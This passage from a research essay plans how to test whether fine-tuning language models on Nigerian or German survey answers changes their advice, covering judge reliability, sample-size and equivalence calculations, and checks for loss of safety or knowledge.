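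Knowledge tests can also miss obvious damage. Jo trained another copy of the model on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, and its MMLU results improved. But this copy had learned to stop early, so it often ended jokes before the punchline and cut off about a third of its stories.

The team should also read a random sample of ordinary conversations, because nobody would think to test for a side effect like missing punchlines. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) suggests a way to make this more systematic, which is to show a strong model the complete training data, ask it to list up to four behaviours that the training would cause, and compare the list with what the trained model does. A planned test would probably also have missed any side effect that isn't on the list.

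### Who judges the replies

Nigerians should judge the advice meant for Nigerians. They would read two replies to the same dilemma without knowing which model wrote them, then say separately which reply better reflects how people around them think and which would be more helpful to the person with the dilemma. The first judgment measures fit with the population, but only the second helps show whether the advice is better.

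Weeber and colleagues had about 500 participants for each of their four experiments, and each participant rated eight descriptions. The same design would give about 4,000 comparisons here. Ratings from the same person resemble one another, so they provide less information than independent ratings. If the correlation within a person is 0.1, dividing 4,000 by $1+7\times0.1=1.7$ gives the equivalent of about 2,350 independent comparisons, which is enough to detect a preference of 53% to 47%. The main weakness would be the sample, because online panels tend to miss people with poor internet access.

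People can't read hundreds of thousands of texts, so models would have to judge most of them. Judges disagree even about simple concepts. In the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic compared its own graders with GPT-5 on 250 prompts and found that their ratings differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one was neutral and sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. If survey tuning made a model vaguer, it would look fairer to such a judge.

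Another problem is that Arora and colleagues used the same model to label the values in their training data and to detect values in the trained models' texts. If that model labels politeness as empathy, training will make the texts more polite, and the same model will score them as more empathetic. A judge model with a Western bias may also favor stereotypes of Nigerians when it rates whether advice suits them.

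Even if a judge makes errors at the same rates on every copy, those errors make real changes harder to detect. Suppose the judge catches 80% of biased replies and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A true fall in biased replies from 20% to 17% then looks like a fall from 24% to 21.9%, and detecting it takes about 6,300 prompts per copy, compared with 2,600 for a perfect judge. If the judge's error rates differ between the copies, more prompts won't help. The team should have people label a few hundred replies from each copy, check the judge against those labels and use judges from at least two companies.

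### How many prompts

The figure of 2,600 comes from the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 20% to 17%, which sets $z_\beta=0.84$, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, which sets $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$. This gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.16+0.1411)}{0.03^2}\approx 2{,}600$$

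independent prompts for each model. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple the number.

Testing the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. If 5% of replies change from biased to unbiased and 2% change the other way, about 610 prompts are enough to detect the difference, because prompts where nothing changes add no noise.

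Independence is the difficult condition to meet, because *IssueBench* has millions of prompts but only 212 issues, and a model's essay and blog post on the same issue will tend to agree. If the correlation between texts on the same issue is 0.1, 212 issues give no more information than $212/0.1=2{,}120$ independent prompts, however many templates the team adds. Comparing the models on the same issues reduces this problem, because much of what the texts on an issue have in common cancels out. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly has a similar limit. Weeber and colleagues drew 200 answers to each description, up to 518,400 per model, but grouped them by description when they calculated their standard errors.

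The formula also covers only a comparison of one trained copy with another. A difference between one Nigerian copy and one German copy might come from chance in the training. To draw a conclusion about Nigerian and German answers, the team must compare the five Nigerian runs with the five German runs. They should also choose one main outcome beforehand, because testing ten independent outcomes at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when there are no real effects.

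### Showing that nothing got worse

A claim of no harm needs a different kind of test. Suppose the untouched model refuses 90% of 200 harmful requests and the survey-tuned copy refuses 87%. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 9, so the study is too small to show that safety was unaffected. A smaller study would be even more likely to produce a nonsignificant result.

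An equivalence test assumes that fine-tuning made a meaningful difference unless the data show otherwise. The team first decides how large a loss would matter, say 2 points. It then claims equivalence only if the data rule out a larger change in either direction, which usually means that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. For safety and knowledge, where only a loss is harmful, the lower limit just has to be above −2.

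If fine-tuning left a 90% refusal rate unchanged, the team would have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of about 4.7 points or more with 500 prompts. Ruling out a loss of 2 points takes about 2,800 prompts, so AdvBench alone is too small unless the two models give the same result on most prompts. MMLU has 14,042 questions, enough to rule out a loss of about 1.4 points for a model that gets 65% right.

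Choosing the margin is a judgement about risk, not statistics. A margin of two points might be acceptable for school maths but far too large for requests for help with a weapon.

### What each view predicts

| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer view | The Nigerian and German copies give different advice with no country named, in the direction in which the two surveys differ | Their survey answers differ clearly, but their advice passes an equivalence test |
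| Agnostic view | Survey scores are a poor guide to advice, so the link has to be measured for each model and method | A link measured in some models and countries accurately predicts the change in advice in others |
| Damage view | The survey-tuned copies lose more safety, knowledge or variety than the copy trained on unrelated data | No loss exceeds the margin in any of the models |

The transfer and damage views could both be right. If the Nigerian, German and shuffled copies all changed in the same way, that would suggest they had become better at following instructions. Even a clear success for the transfer view would show only that the advice changed in the expected direction. Judging whether the advice improved would require the Nigerian raters' answers to their second question.

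The result that would count against the agnostic view may be easier to obtain than it sounds. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models on replies that showed a certain trait, then measured how often the trait appeared in areas the training data didn't cover. When each rate was converted to a position on the normal curve, the rates in different areas often had a straight-line relationship. The same line often held across models and training settings. If survey answers and advice were related in this way, a developer could estimate the change in advice from the survey score. However, those models were trained on whole replies, which are much closer to advice than a single-letter survey answer is.

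The team would look for such a line by saving each copy at several points during training and plotting its advice against its survey answers. A flat line would mean that survey training can continue indefinitely without affecting advice. The plot would also measure something like the survey cue $s$ in the toy model.

### Whether any study comes close

No 2026 study appears to have used this full design, though a few have used parts of it. Arora and colleagues have the best range of tests, but they didn't train on survey answers. They used 6,360 *IssueBench* prompts and also tested refusals, human-like language, knowledge, school maths and truthfulness. Scores for knowledge and maths hardly changed.

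Jo's comparison of free text before and after survey training is the most direct attempt at such a test, but it was very small. The model had 1 billion parameters, and Jo read 100 replies to each of eight questions, two of which were political (the death penalty and universal healthcare). Jo saw no difference, but in a comparison this small that is not evidence that the text was equivalent before and after training.

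Most other work this year was limited to surveys, and none of these studies tuned a frontier model on survey data. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei tested four commercial models without fine-tuning them and fine-tuned only open-weight models, with 9 and 70 billion parameters. Outsiders could run part of the design on a commercial model through a vendor's fine-tuning service, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. But outsiders couldn't measure how much the weights changed, and they could train only on data the vendor accepts.
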